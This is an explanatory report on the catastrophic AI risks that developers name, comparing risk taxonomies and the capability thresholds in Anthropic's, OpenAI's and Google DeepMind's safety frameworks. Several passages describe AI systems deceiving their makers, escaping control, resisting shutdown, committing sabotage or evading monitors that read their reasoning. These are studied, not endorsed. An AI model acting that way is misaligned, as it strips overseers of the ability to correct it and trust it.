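# Misuse, Accidents and Structural Dangers: The Major Risks Named by AI Developers, with Biological and Cyber Attack in Detail

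## The risks that AI developers name

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems also warn that those systems could cause a catastrophe. Most of the warnings come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is run by Sam Altman; Anthropic, which makes Claude and is run by Dario Amodei; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and is run by Demis Hassabis. Their best products are called frontier models, a term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The disasters these men describe range from a terrorist making a virus with a chatbot's help to a system that nobody can switch off.

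Some of these warnings were made before the companies had released any products. In 2014 Elon Musk, who went on to co-found OpenAI and later its rival xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". A year later Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". Both quotations were collected by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and so has its own reasons for collecting them. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later Amodei told US senators that AI could enable people to make biological weapons within two to three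 years.

In 2023 Altman spoke of "lights out for all of us", but in 2025 he expected the arrival of superhuman AI to feel "impressive but manageable". By September 2026 he was gloomier again. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he told Axios, the news site that published *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

### The letter to Congress

On June 4, 2026, the heads of competing laboratories, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed an open letter to Congress. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also signed. The full text is in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their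 rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A newsletter from NSCEB (2026), the US commission on biotechnology and national security, reported that 69 leaders backed the letter in the first week, and dozens of scientists have signed since.

The signatories make fairly modest claims about AI. They write that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures in their own fields, but they call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They are more confident that models are improving fast, and they see "a real possibility" that the lack of knowledge which has kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands will "meaningfully erode".

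The signatories' request concerns a different industry, which sells synthetic DNA and RNA to laboratories online. They want Congress to require these sellers, and the makers of synthesis machines, to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate. Sellers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat to its source. Many large providers already do this voluntarily. The signatories add that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". That must have made the letter easier to sign, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of what the signer thinks of AI.

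Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that its writers ask almost every AI leader they meet which AI risk worries them most, and that almost all privately name "a killer pathogen" that spreads too silently and quickly for anyone to stop. The column doesn't name these leaders, so outsiders can't check how many answered or how the conversations went. Its writers consider this outcome plausible but say it "isn't a likely scenario".

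### Three lists

When the executives set out their worries at length, the pathogen turns out to be one item among several, and the lists differ.

Altman described "three sort of scary categories" of risk at a banking conference on July 22, 2025, when an audience member asked what keeps him up at night (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). In the first, "a bad guy gets superintelligence first" and uses it before the rest of the world can defend itself. His examples were a bioweapon, an attack on the US power grid and a raid on the financial system. The second was loss of control, where a system refuses to let people turn it off. This worried him less than the first, though he thought it would be very grave if it happened. He found the third hard even to imagine. In it, the models "kind of accidentally take over the world"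 without rebelling and without anyone intending harm, because people come to rely on advice they cannot understand, until even a president can do no better than do what ChatGPT recommends.

Amodei's list is longer and much more worked out. He published it on January 26, 2026, in an essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, who appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser ought to fear from it. He has five answers:

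- The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own, which he calls autonomy risks.
- Terrorists or other destructive people might put them to work.
- A dictator or a rogue company might use them to seize power.
- They might wreck the economy simply by being so productive, through mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth.
- The world might change so fast that something else breaks.

He does not claim that any of this is certain, or even likely.

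Biology is "by far" his greatest worry among the destructive uses. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a highly trained molecular biologist with a career and a lot to lose, and people like that seldom want to murder strangers. People who do want to kill strangers mostly lack the skill and discipline to release a plague. A model that could coach an average person through the work for weeks or months would give that ability to people who have the motive.

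Amodei also raises what he thinks is the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen anyone else make. Even if a model could help, the people it would help most might not bother, because the work would take months, they might catch the disease, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. He grants the point but calls it "very flimsy protection", since such a motive "only has to materialize once". His claim about timing is more hedged than the one he made to the Senate, and it is hard to disprove. He writes that models "are approaching (or may already have reached)" the knowledge needed.

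He writes that people should probably worry substantially more about the use of AI to seize power than about destruction by individuals and small groups. The Chinese Communist Party is first on his list of those who might seize it. The list also includes AI companies, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to say. He discusses cyber attacks in just one paragraph. He expects AI to become the main means of carrying them out, but he thinks they are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

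Hassabis told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that there are "two main buckets of risk". The first is bad actors, from individuals to rogue nations, who repurpose useful technology for harm. For instance, a system for finding cures could be used to find toxins. The second is artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, once it acts more independently and its makers struggle to control it. He named the same two categories in a later Bloomberg interview, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*.

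| Risk | Altman, July 2025 | Amodei, January 2026 | Hassabis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actors | Yes: an adversary of the US | Yes: loners, terrorists, states | Yes: individuals to rogue nations |
| Biological attack | Yes, as an example | Yes, his main worry about destructive misuse | Toxins, as an example |
| Cyber attack | Yes: power grid, banks | Yes, below biology | No |
| Loss of control | Yes, below misuse | Yes | Yes |
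| Concentration of power | Only as one side getting superintelligence first | Yes, above destruction by small groups | No |
| Economic disruption | No | Yes | No |

A "no" means only that the man did not list the item as a danger. Altman and Hassabis both talked about jobs in the same appearances, and both expected new work to replace much of what disappears. One danger Altman named, the gradual handover of decisions to machines, fits none of the rows well. It is a kind of loss of control, but one in which the system does exactly what people ask.

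### Threat models, uplift and safeguards

Two people who warn of bioweapons may fear quite different events. A threat model specifies who might do the harm, with what resources, by which steps, and where AI would help. Altman worries about an enemy of the United States that has a superintelligent system before anyone else does, while Amodei worries about a loner or a small group using the same model as everyone else. A chatbot that refuses dangerous questions might well stop the loner, but it would not stop a hostile power with its own system.

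Uplift is how much better someone performs a task with an AI system than with the other means they have, such as the internet. The comparison with virologists in the letter to Congress concerns what a model can answer, so it doesn't measure uplift or establish how far a beginner with that model would get in a laboratory. Amodei does make a claim about uplift. He says that, by Anthropic's own measurements in mid-2025, models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. How much such an increase matters depends on the likelihood of success without the model. An attacker whose chance triples from one in ten thousand will still almost certainly fail, but one whose chance triples from one in five will probably succeed.

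Developers use safeguards against such risks, which are measures to keep people from using a capable model for harm. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they also filter requests and answers, vet users, and protect the model from theft. Most of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping the model on computers it controls. A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up that control, because it publishes the parameters (the numbers that training produces) and anyone can then run and alter the model. Hassabis, who calls such models open source, told Perrigo that after release "the whole world can use it for anything".

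### The suspicion that fear sells

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in September, the obvious response to executives who say the technology is so dangerous is to ask, "why are you racing to build it?" Critics who ask this tend to conclude that the warnings are hypocrisy or marketing. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares for $6.6 billion while the company was warning about the dangers. Saying that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful. Even Hassabis partly agrees with the critics. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) wrote up in June, he complained that some of his peers are "way too certain" and suspected "some ulterior motives behind some of that messaging, raising money, other things".

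Other critics are more concerned with what the warnings distract from. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies make "unsubstantiated claims of power" and draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a similar charge and contrasts AI companies with the nuclear power industry, which knows catastrophic risk well and always played it down. On the American right, JD Vance and Ted Cruz have also made versions of the objection. Vance worried that rules written at the urging of the big AI companies would protect those companies from competitors.

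The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies seek regulation to shut out rivals. Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, which a large company can bear more easily than a small one. But in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, which would be an odd thing to say if he wanted to use licensing against his rivals. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York that exempt smaller companies, so the burden falls on Anthropic and its largest competitors. The letter to Congress is weak evidence either way, because the rule it proposes would cost AI companies almost nothing. If the rule favours any incumbents, it favours the DNA suppliers that already screen their orders, several of which signed the letter.

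Many people with a financial stake in AI do not warn of catastrophe, which weakens the claim that such warnings are an industry strategy. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said at a Paris summit in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed talk of existential risk as "complete B.S."

Bender's complaint is better supported. A developer can be sincerely worried about pathogens and also find it convenient to talk about them. None of the three lists has a heading for environmental damage or the treatment of workers, and Altman's remark about young people who let ChatGPT make their decisions is one of the few mentions of a present harm in any of them.

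People with nothing to sell share part of the worry, which is the best reply to the suspicion about motives. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has issued its own warning about AI. The signatories whom FAI lists include Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, and Andy Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon. They also include academics such as David Relman of Stanford and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI, also signed. But the text they signed is about pathogens and DNA orders, and does not mention machines escaping control or companies seizing power.

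## Misuse, accident and structural risk: how the division works

The executives' lists mostly name disasters, such as a plague, a dead power grid or mass unemployment. Researchers more often sort the dangers by cause, because the same disaster can come about in different ways. A power grid might fail because a hacker attacked it with an AI system's help, because the system running it made an error, or because competing power companies had all handed control to software that none of them took the time to test.

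AI risks are usually divided into three kinds, and each of those failures is an example of one. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In an accident, a system does harm by behaving in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended. Structural risk arises from incentives, competition or the strategic situation, and would largely remain even if any one actor behaved better. Some documents say "malicious use" for misuse and "malfunction" for accident.

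Analysts already sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* for adding a structural perspective. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that analysts kept focusing on the last step before the harm, where somebody misuses the technology or a system fails. The remedies then target that step too. Governments write ethical guidelines, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish the culprits, although the causes may have started much earlier.

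### Whose behaviour would have to change

Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify a risk by asking whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. If the answer is a malicious person, it is misuse, and the remedy is to change that person's motives, incentives or access to the technology. If the answer is an engineer who should have been more patient, competent or cautious, it is an accident. The risk is structural if changing any one person's behaviour would barely reduce the danger, because other people face the same pressures and would do much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

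Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to cause it. The armies' train schedules interlocked, so a government had to decide quickly and mobilise fully or not at all. That left very little room for leaders who were unsure what their neighbours intended and mostly wanted to defend themselves. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If the interpretation is right, though, the railways contributed to the war without anyone misusing them and without any malfunction.

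The danger Altman found hardest to imagine, people coming to rely on advice they can't understand, looks structural by this test. If one president refused to follow ChatGPT's advice, everyone else could still follow it, and by Altman's account that president would only govern worse than the others.

### How AI changes the situation, and how the situation changes AI

Structural causes can work in two directions. In the first, AI changes people's situation in ways that push even sensible people towards dangerous choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think analysts have worked this out most clearly for nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after it has been hit. AI could make it much easier to collect and process the data that reveal where an enemy keeps its missiles and submarines. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has a reason to escalate before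 that happens, even if it doesn't want to attack anyone. AI would then have made war more likely, even though the war itself might involve no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it "remains to be seen" how plausible this is.

They make a similar argument about cyber operations. Many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders. If so, states will feel more pressure to break into each other's networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis. They apply the same reasoning to the economy. AI may favour big companies and so produce monopolies, make it attractive to replace workers with machines, and make personal data easier to collect and sell. All of this could happen even if every system worked properly and nobody obviously misused one.

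In the other direction, the existing situation makes people build or use AI less safely than they otherwise would. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, on autonomous weapons. He knew that such weapons might fail dangerously, and he expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". A planner on the other side can reason the same way, and then each waits for a sign that the other has started. Within a country, a legislature or regulator with the money and competence can change such incentives for everybody at once, but no authority can do that between countries.

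### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most detailed example is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, since such systems were known to be brittle. On that account, the crash was a technical accident, and the remedy was a better vision system.

Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had turned the brake off because they were afraid that an overly sensitive one would make their car look bad beside its competitors. The crash was still an accident, in that nobody wanted it, but better vision would not have helped, and the remedy now seemed to be more careful engineers.

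Uber's engineers took this risk because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive with their progress. The chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that more and better engineers might have helped, but that the pressures on them also had to change.

There is little misuse in this case, because no one set out to hurt anybody. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse broadly, as using AI in an unethical manner, and malice is only the clearest example. A strict reader could count disabling a car's brake to please the boss as misuse.

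The example also doesn't fit their own test well. If one team had left the brake on, the victim would have lived, so changing a single agent's behaviour would have prevented this death. The pressure would have remained, though, and the same team or a competitor's might have taken some other shortcut later. The structural account therefore explains why such crashes remain likely better than it explains why this one happened.

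*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, proposes treating structure primarily as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including misuse and accidents. Asking what share of AI risk is structural therefore makes little sense, but one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would help.

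### Three later schemes

Later writers have kept misuse almost unchanged but rearranged nearly all the other categories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has four categories: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) also has four: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Dafoe, who had moved to the company, is a co-author. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to write, returns to three: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

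The table compares how each scheme classifies the same cases. The second case is a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues something other than what its developers intended. Where a document doesn't discuss a case directly, the classification is inferred from that document's definitions.

| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
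| A terrorist gets help from a model | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A misaligned system deceives its makers and escapes their control | Accident | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Malfunctions, under loss of control |
| A system burns out a power line because it doesn't know that the line needs repair | Accident | Organisational risks | Mistakes | Malfunctions, under reliability |
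| Companies skip safety work to keep up with rivals | Structural | AI race | Structural risks | No category; a difficulty in managing risk |
| People depend on AI advice until they can no longer judge it | Structural | AI race | Structural risks | Systemic risks, under human autonomy |

The classification of misaligned systems has changed the most. In 2019 they counted as one kind of accident, alongside a car that misreads the road. Hendrycks and colleagues separate organisational risks from rogue AIs. Organisational risks are failures like those that led to Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where an organisation has a weak safety culture or suppresses its employees' concerns. Rogue AIs are dangerous because the system itself may drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive people.

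These categories overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues count the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use, so whether a rogue system falls under that heading depends on whether someone released it on purpose. They class the theft of a model as an organisational risk because better security at the company would have prevented it, even though the thief presumably means harm.

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. A mistake has no adversary, because the system did not know that its action would do harm, as with the power line in the table. Separating misalignment from mistakes therefore requires a definition of what a system knows, and theirs is very loose. They count harm as misalignment if the reason for it lies in the system or its training and one could in principle predict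 the harm from there, even if the system could never put the reason into words. They count it as a mistake if the reason lies in circumstances that nobody told the system about. Their example is a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who is at a funeral.

By this definition, a program that rejects loan applications from minorities is misaligned, and so is a chatbot that praises an argument because the user likes it. The distinction between misalignment and honest mistakes has a practical purpose, though calling either of these systems an adversary seems a stretch. A system that makes honest mistakes does not resist testing, so ordinary safety engineering should work on it about as well as it does on human error. A misaligned system may give wrong answers that stand up to scrutiny. Shah and colleagues want developers to treat it as an untrusted insider, with close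 monitoring and limited access, as a security department would treat an employee who might be a spy.

One leading developer's plan covers only misuse and misalignment, leaving out the other two categories in its scheme, mistakes and structural risks. The developer expects ordinary precautions to make severe mistakes much less likely than severe misuse or misalignment. It sets structural risks aside because a developer can't do much about them alone and they often need new norms or institutions, though it expects some of the planned work to help with them as well.

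Bengio and colleagues return to the 2019 classification of the misaligned system, listing loss of control under malfunctions, together with invented information and faulty code. In each case, a system behaves in harmful ways that people did not expect. The drawback is that one heading now covers failures that call for very different precautions.

The systemic risks that Bengio and colleagues list are harms from the widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses and weaker critical thinking. These belong to the first of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions, in which AI changes the situation. The second direction is missing from the list of risks, although Bengio and colleagues discuss the pressure to put speed ahead of caution as one of the things that make AI risks hard to manage.

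The word "systemic" is also confusing, because the EU's AI Act uses it for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever the cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that the EU's code of practice for these models includes cyber attack and biological weapons among its systemic risks. The international report instead classifies biological attack as malicious use.

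Another option is to take racing out of the categories. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) separates risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks at once. Similarly, Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, keep misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as categories and treat competition, coordination failures and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers" that make all three worse. This suits competition well and is close to treating structure as a perspective. It works less well for accidents, which they also list as an amplifier, because a fatal crash caused by a plain error then has no category.

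### The dispute over the word "accident"

Some researchers also object to the older division between accident and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger asked his colleagues to stop applying it to existential risk (the danger of human extinction or something comparably final). He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulators step in, as he would with any technology that can harm outsiders. If a catastrophe follows, he thinks the people responsible should have known better, and that some of them almost certainly will have known. He wrote in the discussion below his post that "A known side-effect is not an accident," and he thinks calling it one absolves those people by suggesting that nobody could have seen it coming.

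Krueger doesn't think "misuse" is right either, since it suggests that someone wanted the catastrophe. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some extra risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. So a scheme with only accidents and misuse leaves out the kind of disaster he considers most likely, which he compares to climate change.

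Rohin Shah, later the first-named author of the Google DeepMind scheme, replied that "accident" often has the opposite effect to the one Krueger fears. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" excuses everyone, because it suggests that the situation was at fault and that no particular person or company did wrong. He agreed that "accident" sounds blameless when the subject is something other than a company deploying a product. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

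Olivier Coutu wrote that road safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" for the reason Krueger gives. Steven Byrnes replied that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, had assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger thought the real problem was that "accident" sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

Byrnes wanted to keep a word like "accident" because, in his experience, newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody will order it to, even after many corrections. He needs a way to say that the people who switched the system on never wanted this. But he agreed with Krueger that the two categories leave things out. If two countries at war both use advanced AI systems, the systems do what their generals ask, and everyone dies in the crossfire, Byrnes would call that neither an accident nor misuse.

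Shah's argument about the word is more convincing, at least where a company has released a product. Engineers and investigators often say "accident" without meaning that nobody is to blame. But Krueger's complaint about the missing category still holds, because it doesn't depend on what the word suggests. Uber's engineers did not intend a death, but they chose to run the car without an emergency brake. The term "accident" does not distinguish them from an engineer who could not have known of the danger.

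Lawyers have finer distinctions for this, which a commenter set out below *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*:

- Intent, where the person wanted the harm. This is close to misuse.
- Oblique intent, where the person knew that the harm would follow as a side effect.
- Recklessness, where the person knew that it might follow.
- Negligence, where the person should have known that it might.
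- Accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

Calling all unintended harm an accident merges the last four. Switching off the brake would be reckless if the engineers understood the danger, and negligent if they didn't but should have. Few schemes for classifying AI risks make such distinctions, though Chin mentions one, organized by accountability, that includes "willful indifference".

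The *Clarifications*' main writer later lost some patience with dividing risks this way, writing in a reply to a comment that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of "a complicated mixture of all three". One could still label each risk by what it mostly comes from, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean. For example, researchers might publish a language model because publishing is good for their reputations, and a propagandist might then use it to produce misinformation at scale. Both the researchers' incentives and the propagandist's malice would have contributed to the harm.

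Krueger recommends the *Clarifications* as a primer, but he also writes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. If most harms are mixtures, and structure is a perspective that applies to all of them, it is hard to say what that claim measures.

### Choosing where to intervene

The division is useful for finding remedies, though it is a poor way to count risks or assign blame. Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause to help find remedies, even though they expect most real cases to be mixtures. One harm can need all three kinds of remedy. If a terrorist orders dangerous DNA, that is attempted misuse, and a seller can stop it by checking the order. A careless seller might let the order through, which better procedures would prevent. Careful checking also costs money, which a less scrupulous competitor saves, so voluntary screening will tend to leave gaps. The law that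 the executives asked Congress for would be a structural remedy for misuse, because it would change every seller's incentives at once.

Some remedies work whether an AI system made a mistake or was misaligned. *How are AI agents used* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents (systems that act with some independence), discusses the two problems together. The incidents it describes happened because agents had tools for irreversible actions, such as sending emails or altering databases. Removing such tools from agents that don't need them helps in both cases, so a company can do this before it knows whether an agent misunderstood its task or was pursuing something else.

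Chin would replace the categories with seven separate questions about each risk and match precautions to the answers. One question is whether anyone intends the harm. If so, developers should check who their customers are, and if not, they should investigate failures and improve accountability. Another is whether the danger comes from a system succeeding at something people don't want or failing at something they do want. This question is useful for misaligned systems because it distinguishes a capable system with the wrong goal from an unreliable one. But answering the questions still takes judgement. For example, Chin rates chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as harms that fall mainly on those directly involved in the activity, which is odd because such attacks could kill many people who have no part in it.

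The strongest reason to distinguish misuse from misalignment is that a remedy for one can make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that does what people want more faithfully can also do so for a terrorist, and a company that measured only how well its model follows instructions would miss this risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment need not have this effect in principle, and they recommend adding other protections, above all good governance.

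Structural remedies are the hardest to put in place because they need many actors to coordinate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some hope from the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

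## How developers turn a named risk into a threshold

A company can decide on its own how capable a model must become before it gets stronger protection. Anthropic was the first to publish such rules, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. All three rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and links to safeguards.

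Developers all follow much the same procedure. A developer chooses a threat model, such as an amateur who wants to make a known biological weapon. It then works out what an AI model would have to be able to do for that threat to become real, and that capability becomes the threshold. Staff test each new model against the threshold, sometimes with outside help. If the model crosses it, the developer must apply the matching safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the policy's 2026 rewrite, calls these requirements "if-then" commitments. They were meant for risks that did not exist when the policy was written but might appear quickly.

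Tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the threshold describes what someone could do with the model in the real world, and a test measures something narrower. Developers therefore often act as if the model has crossed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower of the company's two biological thresholds. Anthropic applies the protections for that threshold anyway, and considers the exact answer less important once they are in place.

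### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has four thresholds. In other documents, the company calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

- CB-1, non-novel chemical and biological weapons: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
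- CB-2, novel chemical and biological weapons: the model can stand in for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. With it, a well-resourced team could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic earlier called high-stakes sabotage: people rely heavily on the system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and hide what it does. It could therefore plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.
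- Automated research and development: the system can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

The footnotes to CB-2 define its terms. The harm must be at least comparable to COVID-19. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and "a small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. The baseline is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

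Anthropic (2026) says on the policy's web page that it rewrote CB-2 in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The February *Risk Report* (2026), the first of Anthropic's regular assessments of all its models together, had described moderately resourced attackers and damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts, and not other ways it might help. He is right, but the new version is also broader in one respect, because it requires much less damage.

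Whether a model crosses the threshold for misaligned systems depends on how it is used as well as what it can do. The same model could cross it at a company that lets it write and approve important code, but not at one where people check everything.

Anthropic has had the most trouble with automated research. For now, the company tests only for automation of AI research, and a model can cross the threshold in two ways. The model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Alternatively, AI progress could double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed it up further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the speed of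 progress would produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year.

In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace steady. It reasoned that the two effects might continue to cancel out. Anthropic admits that the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement by AI, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

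### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It focuses on severe harm, which means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. The news story *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that a High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and that a Critical one could open unprecedented pathways. A High model requires safeguards before release, and a Critical model also requires them during development.

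| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
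| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a broad goal alone |
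| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

High in biology and CB-1 describe nearly the same person, someone with basic training who wants a known weapon. Both companies also use a fixed past year as the baseline for at least one of their biological thresholds. If developers compared each model only with the previous year's models, every step could look small while the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

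The framework dates from April 2025. In a post of May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out cyber abilities at the framework's highest level, Critical, in its upcoming model Astra.

### Google DeepMind and the other developers

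Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the framework's third version, from September 2025, the weapons level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber level applies the same harm test to high-impact cyber attacks. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small increase in the chance of an enormous attack can count. Testers therefore also have to estimate how many attackers there are and how often they would succeed.

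The company also has a level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. It has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a roughly comparable cost.

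The last two levels, which Google DeepMind treats as exploratory, concern a model that might undermine human control. A model reaches the first level when it can use information about its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra precautions, the company can't rule out that it would undermine human control. It reaches the second when the company can't rule this out even with automated monitors reading the model's written reasoning.

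Meta's February 2025 framework covers cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable a specific catastrophe. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, covers weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomy. xAI's, from August 2025, covers malicious use and loss of control, but some of its limits apply to the model's behaviour with safeguards switched on. For example, the model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, a test that a very dangerous model could pass by refusing reliably.

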